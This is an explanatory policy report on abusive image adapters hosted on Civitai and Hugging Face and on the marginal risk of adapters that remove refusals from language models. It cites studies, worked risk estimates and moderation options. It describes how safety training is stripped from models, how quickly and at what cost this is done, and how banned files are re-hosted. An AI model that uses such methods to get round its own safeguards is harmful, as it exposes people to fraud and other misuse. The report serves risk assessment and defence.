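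*Exploring the Use of Abusive Generative AI Models on Civitai* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) covers all 87,042 models and 2.7 million images that Civitai had published by mid-December 2023. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) examines only models of celebrities, and *Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026) examines only models advertised on eight sites for uses that the sites' rules prohibit or restrict. Most of the models in each study were adapters.

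| Study | Models covered | Data up to | Share that are adapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | All models on Civitai | December 2023 | 84% |
| Hawkins and colleagues | Models tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai | December 2024 | 80% |
| Wang and colleagues | Models for prohibited or restricted uses on eight sites | May 2026 | 95% |

By contrast, most of the uncensored language model files that researchers have found are complete, quantized models. The most likely reason for the difference is that image users want many things from the same base model. Wei and colleagues found that 65% of models had tags for fictional characters and entertainment, and 35% for art styles. Someone who wants fifty characters can download one base model and fifty small adapters instead of fifty complete models.

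### Paid requests

Civitai users who can't find the adapter they want can pay someone to make it. They post a "bounty", a public request with a reward in Buzz, the site's virtual currency, which costs one dollar per 1,000 Buzz. Other users submit entries, and the requester rewards one or more of them.

Ghosh and colleagues collected 4,847 bounties posted between October 2023 and January 2025. Of these, 2,984 (62%) were for an adapter and 1,475 (30%) were for finished images or other pictures. Most bounties were therefore for a reusable tool, which other people can also use once someone has made it. Sexual or otherwise adult requests made up 48% of all bounties, and their weekly share had passed half by September 2024.

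The study identified 323 requests for deepfakes, images of identifiable real people. Of these, 289 targeted women and 31 targeted men. Only 24 openly asked for adult content, but that count doesn't show how people used the results, because an adapter that produces images of a person in ordinary clothes can be combined with one that produces nudity. After other users objected to one request, the requester said the woman in the pictures was his wife. Neither the site nor the other users had a reliable way to check whether she had agreed. 404 Media's *Giant AI Platform Introduces ‘Bounties’ for Deepfakes of Real People* had already reported at least one request for a deepfake of a private person with little public presence online.

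The bounties averaged $6.00 for adult requests and $5.30 for the rest. In total they paid about $27,000, although some requesters also paid people privately. Such small sums can hardly explain why people made tens of thousands of adapters. Some makers do run businesses, however. Wang and colleagues found a group of 668 models linked to a price list of 649 characters and art styles for which customers could order adapters. The sellers had completed 914 commissions.

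### Who the adapters depict

Hawkins and colleagues at the Oxford Internet Institute carried out the largest count of deepfake models. They found 34,439 models with Civitai's "Celebrity" tag, which people had downloaded 14.9 million times since November 2022. Some depicted people who were not celebrities in the usual sense, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. The researchers didn't generate any images, for ethical reasons. Download counts also can't show how many images people made or what the images contained.

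To learn more about the people depicted, the researchers searched Civitai and Hugging Face for versions of Stable Diffusion and Flux, a newer family of image models, leaving out the least used versions. They labelled 15,349 models by hand and found about 2,080 deepfake models, 96% of which depicted women. Almost 1,900 were on Civitai and fewer than 200 on Hugging Face. The labels relied on names and descriptions, so some genders may be wrong, but not enough to change the pattern.

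Adapters for image models can be trained with little data and time. Many uploaders said they had used as few as 20 pictures, and according to one tutorial, training took 15 minutes on a graphics card with 24 GB of memory. Monthly uploads of celebrity models rose sharply in August 2024, when Flux came out, and reached almost 2,400 that December. A small group made many of these models. One user had uploaded 975, while about half of the 2,804 uploaders had shared only one.

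Wei and colleagues had earlier reported that 23.5% of all Civitai models were deepfakes, which is probably an overestimate. They asked ChatGPT to sort the site's 500 most common model tags into themes and corrected the results by hand, but the deepfake theme still included tags such as "realism" and "model", which also apply to pictures of invented people. They also found, more informatively, that 37% of the images they classed as adult came from models without an adult label. A site that removed only models advertised for sexual use would therefore leave people many other ways to make such images.

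In *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, Wagner and Cetinic (2025) analysed more than 230,000 models and 40 million images from Civitai. They argue that some of the site's design choices and community norms can make users more tolerant of abuse and make some groups less welcome. Wei and colleagues found that adult models received 3.3 times as many downloads as other models and nearly twice as much in tips, which fits this argument. But popularity alone doesn't prove that the design caused the abuse, because demand for sexual images existed long before Civitai.

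### Child sexual abuse material

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) report in the second update to the *International AI Safety Report* that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The update doesn't separate adapters from complete modified models, so it is unclear how much the adapter format contributes.

Civitai appears to have enforced its rules on sexual depictions of minors more strictly than its rules on deepfakes. The company reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models optimised for such material and removing another 5 to 10 a month. Hawkins and colleagues found no models designed to produce photorealistic depictions of minors. But Wang and colleagues classed 1,105 models across the eight sites as sexualising minors, a category that isn't limited to realistic images. Proactive checks can evidently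 keep some prohibited files off a site, but models that sexualise minors are still available in the wider market.

### Rule changes at Civitai

Civitai prohibited sexual images of real people long before it banned models of real people. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) notes that despite this prohibition, the site hosted both pornographic models and models of real people, which users could easily combine. Someone who uploaded an adapter for a real person's likeness could truthfully say that it broke no rules until somebody used it with another file.

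Hawkins and colleagues found that the site's terms still had this gap. Civitai prohibited sexual pictures of real people on an adapter's page but did not clearly prohibit the adapter itself, so uploaders could comply by choosing modest preview images. The site put a notice on some requests for real people, limiting them to work-safe images and giving the person depicted a way to ask for removal. But Ghosh and colleagues found the notice on 86% of the ordinary deepfake requests and only 58% of the adult ones, where it mattered most. In August 2024, Civitai banned requests for real people, but they continued to appear.

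Outside companies had more effect. In an early case, OctoML generated images for Civitai's users on rented servers. According to 404 Media's *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse*, OctoML's executives had said that some of these images could be classed as child sexual abuse material. After the reporting, both companies introduced new measures against abuse. OctoML had this influence because it ran the machines that generated the images, but it had no such control over people who downloaded the adapters and used them at home.

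In April 2025 Civitai banned several kinds of extreme sexual content and depictions of self-harm. It also stopped people from earning money from content showing real people and made that content harder to find. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* reported that payment processors, the companies that handle card payments, had pressed for the changes.

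Despite these concessions, Civitai lost its card processor the following month, as 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off* reported. The company said that customers would be unable to buy Buzz or new memberships by card from 23 May. Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025), dated 22 May, then announced the removal of all models and images based on real people, famous or not, even if the images were innocent. Civitai said it had to make the change to continue talks with specialist payment companies. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reported that Civitai also cited new laws in the United States and Europe.

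Payment companies thus got Civitai to adopt a ban within a few weeks, after years of complaints and press coverage had failed to. They had leverage because Civitai needed to sell Buzz and memberships, even though most adapter makers earned little or nothing. The celebrity models that Hawkins and colleagues counted had received a total of only about $1,500 in tips.

Some creators moved their models to Tensor.Art, a similar site that soon faced the same pressure from payment companies. In July 2025 it "temporarily" restricted pornographic models and models of real celebrities, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*. Several sites relied on payment companies with similar rules, so moving to another commercial host helped creators only briefly.

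### Where the removed adapters went

Users began organising an archive on Discord when Civitai first hinted at new rules. Civitai later gave uploaders a short period to retrieve their models before it removed them. 404 Media then found more than 5,000 of the banned models on Hugging Face (*Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*).

That is a lot of models, but only about 15% of the celebrity models that Hawkins and colleagues had counted the previous December. More may have survived on other sites or private disks, so the total share that survived could be higher. Still, the figure suggests that re-uploading was incomplete where 404 Media looked, and that the ban made at least some adapters harder to get.

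The small size of adapters made this kind of rescue practical. At 100 MB each, 5,000 adapters would take up 500 GB, which fits on an ordinary external drive. The same number of complete 7 GB models would need 35 TB. An organised group could still save those, but copying and storage would cost much more.

Wang and colleagues studied a separate site that indexes and archives models from other hubs. At the end of May 2026, it listed 8,318 models for prohibited or restricted uses, of which 997 (12%) had disappeared from Civitai but were still available through the archive. Their summary mistakenly describes this as 12% of all 23,947 models in the study, rather than 12% of the archive's 8,318 listings. These figures don't show what share of Civitai's removed models survived, because the researchers didn't count the ones that vanished completely.

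The number of listings on the archive also jumped on 24 April 2025, the day after Civitai tightened its rules. Wang and colleagues read this as a rapid migration of models and suggest that the new rules influenced developers' choice of site. It seems at least as likely that the archive imported the models automatically, since so many listings appeared on one day and all of its models came from other hubs. The number of new harmful models on Civitai barely changed, from 451 in April to 446 in May, but the ban on real people came too late in May for these figures to show its effect.

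Some of the archive's listings link to files on Hugging Face. Wang and colleagues traced 3,820 such files to 942 repositories belonging to 424 accounts. About 80% of the repositories had a missing or empty description, so their files would be hard to find through Hugging Face's own search, but the archive's index makes them easy to find. A hub could feasibly investigate a few hundred accounts, provided it checks where outside links lead and doesn't wait for someone to report a blank page.

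Harmful image models are also available outside the archive. Wang and colleagues found 3,930 matching entries for them at two companies that run models for customers, so customers don't have to download anything. Nearly all the entries were at one company. The finding is stronger evidence than any available for language models that commercial hosts will carry large numbers of questionable models, though the companies don't publish how often customers use them.

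### Since the ban

The ban's overall effect is uncertain because nobody appears to have repeated the Oxford count since. Wang and colleagues found 935 models of real people on the eight sites by the end of May 2026, but comparing this with the Oxford count of 34,439 can't show whether the number fell. The Oxford researchers collected everything with one tag, whereas Wang and colleagues ran a limited set of keyword searches and could not detect models whose pages hid their purpose. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) reports more than 29,000 models with suspicious search matches on Civitai and Hugging Face, but the search terms were broad enough to include many harmless models.

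The ban was not fully effective. In February 2026, Biometric Update's *AI platforms flippant about stopping deepfake porn; authorities stepping in*, citing MIT Technology Review, reported that deepfake requests and the responses to them were still available on Civitai, though some may have been old pages that the site had failed to delete. In July, *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes* (Moon, 2026) described an investigation in which most of the Hugging Face models examined would generate non-consensual deepfakes. The investigation doesn't show how many of the adapters from Civitai remained on Hugging Face. Civitai was still operating that month and still using Buzz, according to a copy of its release notes.

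### How refusal-removing adapters differ

An image adapter usually adds something the base model can't reliably draw, such as one person's face, whereas a refusal-removing adapter takes away a behaviour and works for requests on almost any subject. Producing likenesses of 1,000 people on three base models takes 3,000 adapters, because each file covers one person and one base model. Removing refusals from three language models takes three adapters, or perhaps a dozen if people want to choose between methods. A price list of 649 characters makes sense for images, but there is no comparable list of refusals to order one by one.

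The size of Civitai's catalogue is therefore a poor guide to how many refusal-removing adapters will appear. It also doesn't show that people prefer adapters to complete models when they want only one change. People who want uncensored language models mostly seem to choose complete models, which are easier to run.

The variety of refusal-removing adapters could still grow somewhat, since someone might make one that permits security work and another that permits explicit fiction, each leaving other refusals in place. Older adapters also often work badly on new base models, so each major release creates some new demand. Even so, the total would probably depend on the number of popular base models and a few broad uses, rather than on how many people somebody might want to depict, as it can for image adapters of real people.

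Image models also have fewer refusals to remove. Many rely on a separate filter that checks the finished picture, and anyone who runs the model themselves can leave the filter out. Wang and colleagues found the most common such filter in only 45 of the 1,141 complete models in their study. They also compared a sample of 170 harmful models with the 18 base models they were made from, using an AI judge to rate the harmfulness of the pictures from 1 to 5. The base models averaged 3.07, and the altered models averaged 3.49 on their own subjects when the researchers used the triggers. The gap is modest partly because the base models already produced many harmful pictures, and it is not comparable with the large drop in refusals that abliteration causes in a well-guarded language model.

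Some image adapters restore sexual content that a developer tried to leave out, and these are the closest image equivalent of a refusal-removing adapter. Ghosh and colleagues describe adapters as a way to get around a model's safeguards as well as to add new subjects. However, the published counts don't separate adapters that restore sexual content from those for particular people, poses or styles.

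### Which lessons carry over

Of the features of image-model adapters, low cost most clearly applies to refusal-removing adapters too. One person can make an adapter cheaply, and everyone else can use it without repeating the work. Re-uploading is likely to be even easier for refusal-removing adapters. Civitai's users needed an organised effort to save thousands of likenesses, whereas one person with one file can restore the adapter for a popular language model. Advance notice of a removal gives that person time to copy the file.

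A hub that hides an adapter from its own search results would stop some casual users from finding it, as long as no popular outside index links to the file. Reviewers should also be wary of judging an adapter by its page. On Civitai, modest preview pictures could conceal what an adapter was for, and a refusal-removing adapter could just as easily have a vague description or none.

Payment companies' influence over image-model adapters carries over only partly to language models. They could pressure a business that sells access to uncensored models or charges for running adapters, but they would have much less influence over a volunteer who gives an adapter away or a large hub that earns its money elsewhere. They also might not want to intervene. They acted against Civitai over sexual content, and they may not be as concerned about a file that makes a language model answer more questions.

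The biggest difference for enforcement is that a deepfake adapter often carries the name of its victim, who can ask a site to remove it. Removal may protect that person, especially if nobody else has made an adapter of them. A refusal-removing adapter doesn't depict anyone, and someone who receives a fraudulent email written with one is unlikely ever to learn which model or adapter produced it. A hub that waits for victims to complain would therefore probably never hear from them.

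## Does a detachable adapter add risk beyond a full uncensored model?

A detachable adapter usually adds little risk if people can already download and run a full uncensored version of the same model. It can add considerably more when no such version exists, or when the only one is too large for most people to run. Policy analysts use the term "marginal risk" for the risk a release adds to what people could already do without it. Nobody has measured the marginal risk of refusal-removing adapters, so any estimate has to rest on related evidence and explicit assumptions.

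### The marginal-risk framework

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out six steps for judging how much an open model adds to a particular kind of misuse. The paper adapts the steps from threat modelling, which security specialists use to work out who might attack a system and how. Here are the steps for an adapter that a fraudster might use to write phishing emails.

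1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources. In this case it is one person with a laptop and little technical skill.
2. Describe the risk that already exists. Fraudsters sent phishing emails long before language models, and they can already use other uncensored models.
3. Describe the existing defences. Email filters catch many phishing messages whether a person or a model wrote them, and fraud is a crime.
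4. Look for evidence of added risk. Given the existing risk and defences, would the adapter let this person send more emails, or more convincing ones?
5. Consider how easily defenders could respond. They can improve their filters, perhaps with the help of open models.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, such as how quickly models will improve or get cheaper to run.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven published studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. On their own, those six didn't show that open models had added risk, though they weren't necessarily wrong.

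In one example, the paper rates the added risk from using open models to find software flaws as low, because attackers already had automated tools for this and defenders could use the same models. In another, it rates the added risk from sexual images of real people as considerable. Once someone shares a model fine-tuned to depict a particular person, people with no expertise can make such images far more easily than with Photoshop.

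Kapoor and colleagues thought it infeasible to stop the spread of general image models, some of which run on a phone, but they considered a crackdown on models tailored for abusive images feasible and warranted. A model hub could similarly restrict refusal-removing adapters while leaving their base models available. The case for doing so is weaker, though, because refusal-removing adapters have legitimate uses, unlike models built to undress a particular person.

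The first example is dated. It depended on defenders keeping better access to the best tools and on the balance between attack and defence not changing dramatically. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of the research group's findings, reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for six releases of the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes, at roughly $1,000 per release. This doesn't refute the 2024 assessment, because exploiting a known flaw is different from finding a new one, but the assessment should be repeated before anyone relies on it.

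People also disagree about how well defenders can respond. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Delangue argues that the systems that stopped one attack on Hugging Face can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a non-profit, called this overstated, arguing that a hospital can't adapt as fast as a ransomware gang, which can change its tactics in a week.

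Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework doesn't weigh a release's benefits against its risks, cover unforeseen threats, or make companies coordinate. Some of them are employees of Hugging Face, GitHub and Meta, which have an interest in open models remaining easy to share. The framework's steps can still help people who disagree with the group's conclusions find the exact point of disagreement.

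### How the US government used the idea

NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications and information policy, based its July 2024 report on open-weight models on marginal risk. The report counts a risk as marginal only if it meets three conditions:

- It is greater for open models than for closed models of the same class.
- It is greater than the risk from other technologies, such as search engines, and from less powerful AI models.
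- It comes from future releases, over and above the risk from models that are already public.

In the fact sheet published with its report, NTIA (2024) recommended that the government monitor open models but not restrict them for now. The Benton Institute's summary of the recommendations, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, lists the delay between closed and open models as one thing to monitor and restrictions on access as one possible later response.

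A reviewer can rely more safely on NTIA's reasoning than on its conclusion, because the report is about powerful models and gives models with fewer than 10 billion parameters as an example of what falls outside that class. NTIA therefore said little about the small models that people most often uncensor.

NTIA also warned that its approach "does not mean that it is wise to distribute an unsafe open model" just because equally unsafe ones exist. It added that researchers mostly study models after release, so evidence that would justify a restriction may come too late. This is less of a problem for adapters, because the base model is already public and a hub can test an adapter on it before deciding whether to host the file.

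### Choosing the baseline

People may disagree about an adapter's risk because they compare it with different things. Three plausible comparisons lead to different conclusions.

| Situation without the adapter | What the adapter offers | Likely added risk |
|---|---|---|
| No uncensored version exists, and making one is hard | The first easy way to stop this model refusing | Potentially large |
| A full uncensored version exists, and people can run it | Another way to get much the same behaviour | Usually small |
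| No uncensored version exists, but a skilled user could make one in minutes | The same result without the skill | Small for experts, larger for others |

The second comparison depends on how easily people can find and use the full version, not just on whether it exists. 10a Labs argues that a model without quantized copies is not, in practice, available at scale to application developers. In a comment that NTIA quotes, GitHub said that even public files are obscure by default and spread widely only when platforms help people find them. A full checkpoint with ten downloads and no quantized copies is therefore a weak reason to call an adapter harmless.

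The third comparison has some support. *Badllama 3* (Volkov, 2024) reports removing the safety training from Meta's Llama 3 models in minutes of computing time. That time doesn't include learning the method or preparing the training data, which Volkov's organisation, Palisade Research, had already done for earlier projects. Removing the refusals from GLM-5.3 also cost Anthropic thousands of dollars in computing. The claim that "anyone could make one in minutes" is therefore fair for an expert with a moderately sized model, but not for a beginner or for the largest models.

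A reviewer should also consider uncensored versions of other base models, because someone who wants a phishing email doesn't care whether it comes from Llama or Qwen. If a popular uncensored model would work equally well, removing the refusals from an obscure model gives that person almost nothing new, even if nobody has uncensored the obscure one before.

### How a separate file could add risk

The most obvious difference is size, since a refusal-removing adapter can be smaller than 100 MB, as Volkov noted in 2024. At 50 megabits per second, 100 MB downloads in 16 seconds, a 16 GB checkpoint in about 43 minutes, and a 140 GB one in more than six hours. The adapter saves time only for people who already have the base model, since everyone else has to download that too.

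An adapter's small size probably matters more for persistence than for speed, because people can easily keep the file and upload it again. NTIA suggests that takedown requests work better for large models, which are more likely to depend on commercial data centres. An adapter partly undermines this advantage by making the change that uncensors a very large model as easy to share as a short video, although running the model still takes a data centre or a willing host.

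An adapter's reach may matter more than its small size. A full uncensored checkpoint is one model, whereas an adapter may also have some effect on other models fine-tuned from the same base. As an invented example, suppose a base model has 300 such derivatives and people have uncensored 10 of them. If an adapter works on half of the remaining 290, it makes another 145 uncensored models possible. Most of these would give people nothing they couldn't get elsewhere. The exceptions would be specialist models, such as one trained extensively on chemistry or hacking, that have knowledge useful for harm and no existing uncensored version.

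Shared hosting could also give people without suitable hardware cheap access to an uncensored large model, if they find a host that accepts the adapter and doesn't filter the model's output.

Someone might also combine a refusal-removing adapter with one that adds a skill, much as Civitai's users combine a person's likeness with a pose. Having two separate files makes it easier to switch between combinations, but it doesn't create many new ones. People can usually attach the same skill adapter to a full uncensored checkpoint, because that checkpoint is closely related to the base model. The two adapters may also interfere with each other.

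Finally, an existing adapter could work on a new release before anyone has published an uncensored version of it. This would have given people a long head start in 2024, when a high-quality uncensored version of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 took 20 days to appear, according to Volkov. By late 2026, the usual delay for popular models was under three days. Waiting three days matters little to a fraudster, but it could matter a lot to an attacker racing to exploit a newly patched security flaw. The head start also depends on the old adapter working on the new model, which is least likely when the developer has changed the safety training.

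### Why it may add little, or even reduce risk

For most people, a full quantized copy of an uncensored model is easier to use than an adapter. This weakens the case that adapters are dangerous, because the people an adapter should help most, those who can't remove refusals themselves, are also the least likely to match it with the right version of its base model.

The inconvenience may not last, because someone could merge the adapter into the model, quantize the result and redistribute it. If nobody has yet uncensored that model, a full uncensored version could then appear within days. A reviewer who approves the adapter because few people can use it is assuming that nobody will merge and redistribute it.

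An adapter's dependence on one version of a model also limits how well it transfers to new releases, so it can become less useful as people switch to them. But anyone who saved the old base model can keep using the adapter with it.

A clearly labelled adapter has some safety advantages over a full uncensored checkpoint. It leaves the base model intact, so a user who needs the adapter for one task can switch it off afterwards. A company is less likely to build an uncensored model into a product by accident if the change is in a separate, labelled file. A hub can also find and test such files more easily than full models with vague names.

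These advantages reduce risk only when the adapter replaces a full uncensored checkpoint. If a security researcher publishes a labelled adapter instead of a complete altered model, the adapter is probably the safer choice, but uploading both leaves the checkpoint as easy to misuse as before. The advantages also disappear if the uploader gives the adapter a misleading name, as some people did with image adapters.

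### Two cases with invented numbers

This example compares two base models to show how much the baseline matters. The first is small and popular, and uncensored copies are already easy to find. The second is large and has no uncensored version, and no other uncensored model is as capable. "Access" means that someone who wants to misuse the model gets a comparably capable uncensored one working. All the numbers are invented, and the harm scores are in arbitrary units.

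| | Small model with ready copies | Large model with none |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of access without the adapter | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| Chance of access with the adapter | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| People who want to misuse it | 1,000 | 100 |
| Extra people who gain access | 10 | 30 |
| Harm per person with access | 1 | 5 |
| Harm the adapter adds | 10 | 150 |
| Total harm with the adapter available | 910 | 250 |

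The added harm is the increase in the chance of access, multiplied by the number of people who want to use the adapter and the harm each would do. This gives 0.01 × 1,000 × 1 = 10 for the small model and 0.30 × 100 × 5 = 150 for the large one. The large model's adapter adds 15 times as much harm, even though only a tenth as many people want to use it.

Misuse of the small model causes more harm overall, but rejecting the adapter would prevent only about 1% of it. The rest would happen anyway through existing copies, so anyone who wants to reduce it should look for measures that address misuse of those copies, such as better fraud detection.

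The chance for the large model is 0.20 without the adapter because some people have the skill and money to remove its refusals themselves or can pay somebody to do it. The adapter lets more people use the model without refusals, but it can't raise the chance to 0.90, because many people still couldn't run the model or find a host for it. If hosts refused the adapter, the chance with it might be 0.25 instead of 0.50, and the added harm would fall from 150 to 25.

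A rare model that nobody has uncensored belongs in the second column with the large model only if it can do something harmful that the available uncensored models can't, for instance because of specialist training. If it is no more capable than the popular small model, people already have a 0.90 chance of getting something equally useful, so the adapter adds about as little risk as in the first column.

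The maker of an adapter and a hub also face different baselines, because the maker may post the file elsewhere if the hub rejects it. Suppose posting it elsewhere would raise the chance of access for the large model from 0.20 to 0.40. Publishing the adapter anywhere adds that 0.20, and hosting it on the hub adds another 0.10. The hub is responsible for less of the increase than the maker, although 10 more people with access may still be too many.

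Researchers could replace some of these guesses with measurements. They could recruit volunteers with different levels of skill and ask them to make a model answer harmless questions that it wrongly refuses. Half the volunteers would get an adapter, and the other half would get only what is already public. The difference between the two groups' success rates within an hour or a day would directly estimate how much the adapter increases access.

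### Worst-case tests by developers

The harm per person depends on what the model can do once it stops refusing, and a few developers have tested this. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tried to make gpt-oss-120b as dangerous as possible before releasing it. Wallace and colleagues note that earlier open releases mostly came with tests of how often the model refused, which are of little use for judging a model whose refusals an attacker can remove.

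The researchers imagined an attacker with technical expertise, specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. In one version, they only removed the refusals. That model refused almost no unsafe requests and, with some care in training, kept its performance on standard tests. In other versions, they also trained the model to do better at biology or hacking.

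On one set of questions about creating biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer. After further training, it passed the approximate expert baseline of 20%, though it still did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and giving the model a web browser, which suggests that a refusal-removing adapter could produce much of it without expensive training.

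In hacking, removing refusals made no meaningful difference, because the original gpt-oss never refused the test tasks. The additional training barely helped either. None of the models, including OpenAI's closed o3, completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. Removing refusals can't add help the model already gives, so a reviewer should check how often the original model refuses in each area before assuming an adapter adds risk there.

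Filtering a model's training data may not keep it ignorant of the filtered subject. OpenAI roughly halved some of the biology material in gpt-oss's pretraining data, but this evidently wasn't enough to make a noticeable difference. After Wallace and colleagues removed the refusals from o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without this reduction, the two models did about equally well on biology questions. More thorough filtering might make a difference.

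On absolute risk, meaning how dangerous a model is in itself, even the worst-case versions of gpt-oss tested below OpenAI's "High" level. On marginal risk, OpenAI found that another open model already scored at or near gpt-oss's level on most biology tests.

OpenAI was judging its own product and had a reason to want a favourable answer, but at least one of the study's flaws biases the result the other way. Wallace and colleagues didn't give the rival open models the same dangerous training, so the comparison probably overstates how dangerous gpt-oss was relative to them. They also had limited training data and used fairly simple tools, so a determined attacker might get more out of the model than they did.

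A test like this puts a useful upper limit on an adapter's risk. If a million dollars of hostile training didn't make a model dangerous in biology, an adapter that only removes refusals probably won't either. But Wallace and colleagues tested only severe biological and cyber risks, so their results don't show how much an adapter would help with fraud or harassment.

They also compared only test scores, and acknowledge that ease of use could affect risk too. Ease of use is where an adapter differs from a full checkpoint. A worst-case test can show how much harm an uncensored model could do, but judging the adapter's added risk also requires an estimate of how many more people would get such a model because of it.

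A developer that runs such a test has already accounted for the removal of refusals. When OpenAI released gpt-oss, it assumed that people would publish uncensored versions, so the first adapter that removes the model's refusals doesn't prove that the release was more dangerous than the company thought. If a developer relied on refusals in its safety assessment, such an adapter shows that the assessment was incomplete.

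### The problem of many small steps

If people assess marginal risk one release at a time, they can justify almost any total increase in risk. The January 2025 *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al.) describes this as a "boiling frog" scenario, in which many slight increases in risk add up until somebody releases an unacceptably dangerous technology. Suppose a hub rejects any file that raises the chance of access by more than 0.05. Twenty files that each add 0.02 would all pass, but together they would raise it from 0.20 to 0.60.

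Counting only what each release adds to the other can understate their combined effect. Suppose an adapter and a full uncensored checkpoint for the same large model come out in the same week. Either one alone would raise the chance of access from 0.20 to 0.50, and both together would raise it to 0.52. Each maker can truthfully say that their release adds only 0.02 because the other exists, even though the two together add 0.32.

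Defenders of marginal reasoning can reply that it still correctly predicts the effect of a single decision. If the checkpoint stays online, rejecting the adapter will prevent very little misuse while inconveniencing people who want it for legitimate reasons. NTIA favours marginal reasoning partly because it guards against treating open models more strictly than equally risky alternatives.

That reply works for a reviewer who controls only one file, but less well for a large hub, whose rules apply to both adapters and checkpoints. The hub should compare hosting both with hosting neither, while allowing for copies elsewhere. In the example, its rule could change the chance of access by as much as 0.32, even though each separate decision seems to change it by only 0.02.

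Another remedy is to limit absolute risk as well as marginal risk. Wallace and colleagues recommend considering both, because a series of open releases could gradually reach a high level of risk without any single release adding much. For example, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that on one test of practical biological knowledge, the best open and closed models of August 2025 were within five percentage points of estimated expert performance. Another model at that level would have added almost no marginal risk, even if that level was itself worrying.

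An absolute limit is less useful once the available models have passed it, because rejecting one more file doesn't bring the risk back down. Measures that work against every copy, such as better email filters or checks on people who order dangerous materials, can then do more than a hub's rules. Better defences can also keep harm from rising as fast as access does, but Papadatos's comparison of the ransomware gang and the hospital is a reason not to count on that.

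The problem with adapters also grows as the models they modify improve. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on its index of general capability, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Removing refusals from the best open model therefore gives people roughly the capabilities the best closed models had four months earlier, without those models' filters and account checks.

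How far open models lag behind closed ones varies by subject and by who measures it. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated a lag of six to seven months in hacking. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, estimated in July that GLM-5.2 was four to seven months behind in hacking, compared with six to ten months for earlier open models. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, described GLM-5.2 as "significantly less capable" at hacking than the strongest closed American models. The three assessments are compatible because models are improving so quickly that a few months can make a large difference.

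Small models are improving too. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models that can run on a home graphics card match the performance of the best models within a year. If that continues, an adapter for a model running on a home computer in late 2027 could unlock abilities that only the leading companies' models had in late 2026.

A reviewer therefore can't simply reuse last year's assessment of a similar adapter. On Epoch AI's index, gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, scores about 141, and Kimi K2.6, an open model released the following April, scores about 152. Adapters that remove the same share of refusals from these two models could still differ greatly in what they make possible. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) advises developers to repeat their tests after any material change in training methods or how they release a model. It makes sense for a hub to do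 the same whenever someone offers a familiar kind of adapter for a much stronger base model.

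## What model hubs, hosts and developers can do

A hub that considers an adapter too risky can delete it, restrict access to it, label it or make it harder to find. Hosts can refuse to run it, and developers can try to build models that keep more of their refusal behavior when someone tampers with them. None of these measures can recall copies that people already have, so their practical value depends on how much harder they make misuse and how much trouble they cause for everyone else.

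### Labels, access gates and search ranking

Hugging Face's mildest measure is a "not for all audiences" tag. Visitors to a tagged repository see a pop-up and must click "View Content" to continue, though users can turn the pop-up off in their settings. The tag barely inconveniences legitimate users, but it does little to stop anyone else, and a program that downloads the files directly presumably never displays the pop-up. A more specific label, such as "refuses less than its base model", would at least help companies avoid building such a model into a product by accident.

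An access gate makes people log in, accept conditions or wait for approval before they can download a file. Hugging Face considered a related approach in 2022, after Yannic Kilcher uploaded a chatbot trained on posts from the forum 4chan. The company was open to keeping the model online if he added warnings and disabled the features that let visitors try it or deploy it with one click. That would have kept out many casual users while leaving the weights available to researchers. A gate on an adapter would also give the hub a record of who downloaded it. But researchers would lose time and anonymity, and any approved user could repost the file elsewhere without a gate.

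The hub can also leave a file online but stop recommending it. According to ConductAtlas, a service that archives companies' terms, Hugging Face's content policy includes "Unranking the Content". Hugging Face could therefore probably hide altered models from search results, as Tech Against Terrorism has asked, without writing a new rule. Researchers following a citation could still get the file through a direct link, but so could anyone who found it through an outside index.

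### Hugging Face's policy and how it applies it

ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy* explains that Hugging Face can remove content and suspend accounts, and that uploaders can complain if they disagree. Before uploading material that people could use to generate child sexual exploitation or pro-terror content, users must take steps to reduce that risk. ConductAtlas' *Broad Discretionary Moderation for Evolving ML Content* describes a clause that gives Hugging Face broad discretion over machine-learning content, and classifies the clause as unique among the platforms ConductAtlas tracks.

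There is no clear sign that Nvidia's agreement to buy Hugging Face, announced in early September 2026, has changed these rules. The policy text that ConductAtlas captured on 22 August was dated 10 April 2025, so it had apparently been in place for 16 months when the deal was announced. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promised that Hugging Face would "remain an open platform for the entire AI ecosystem", according to Investing News Network's *Nvidia Acquires Hugging Face for US$12.93B Post-Breach* (2026). When Hugging Face removed a modified GLM-5.3 that autumn, the security publication that highlighted the case stressed that nothing linked the decision to Nvidia, Qazinform reported.

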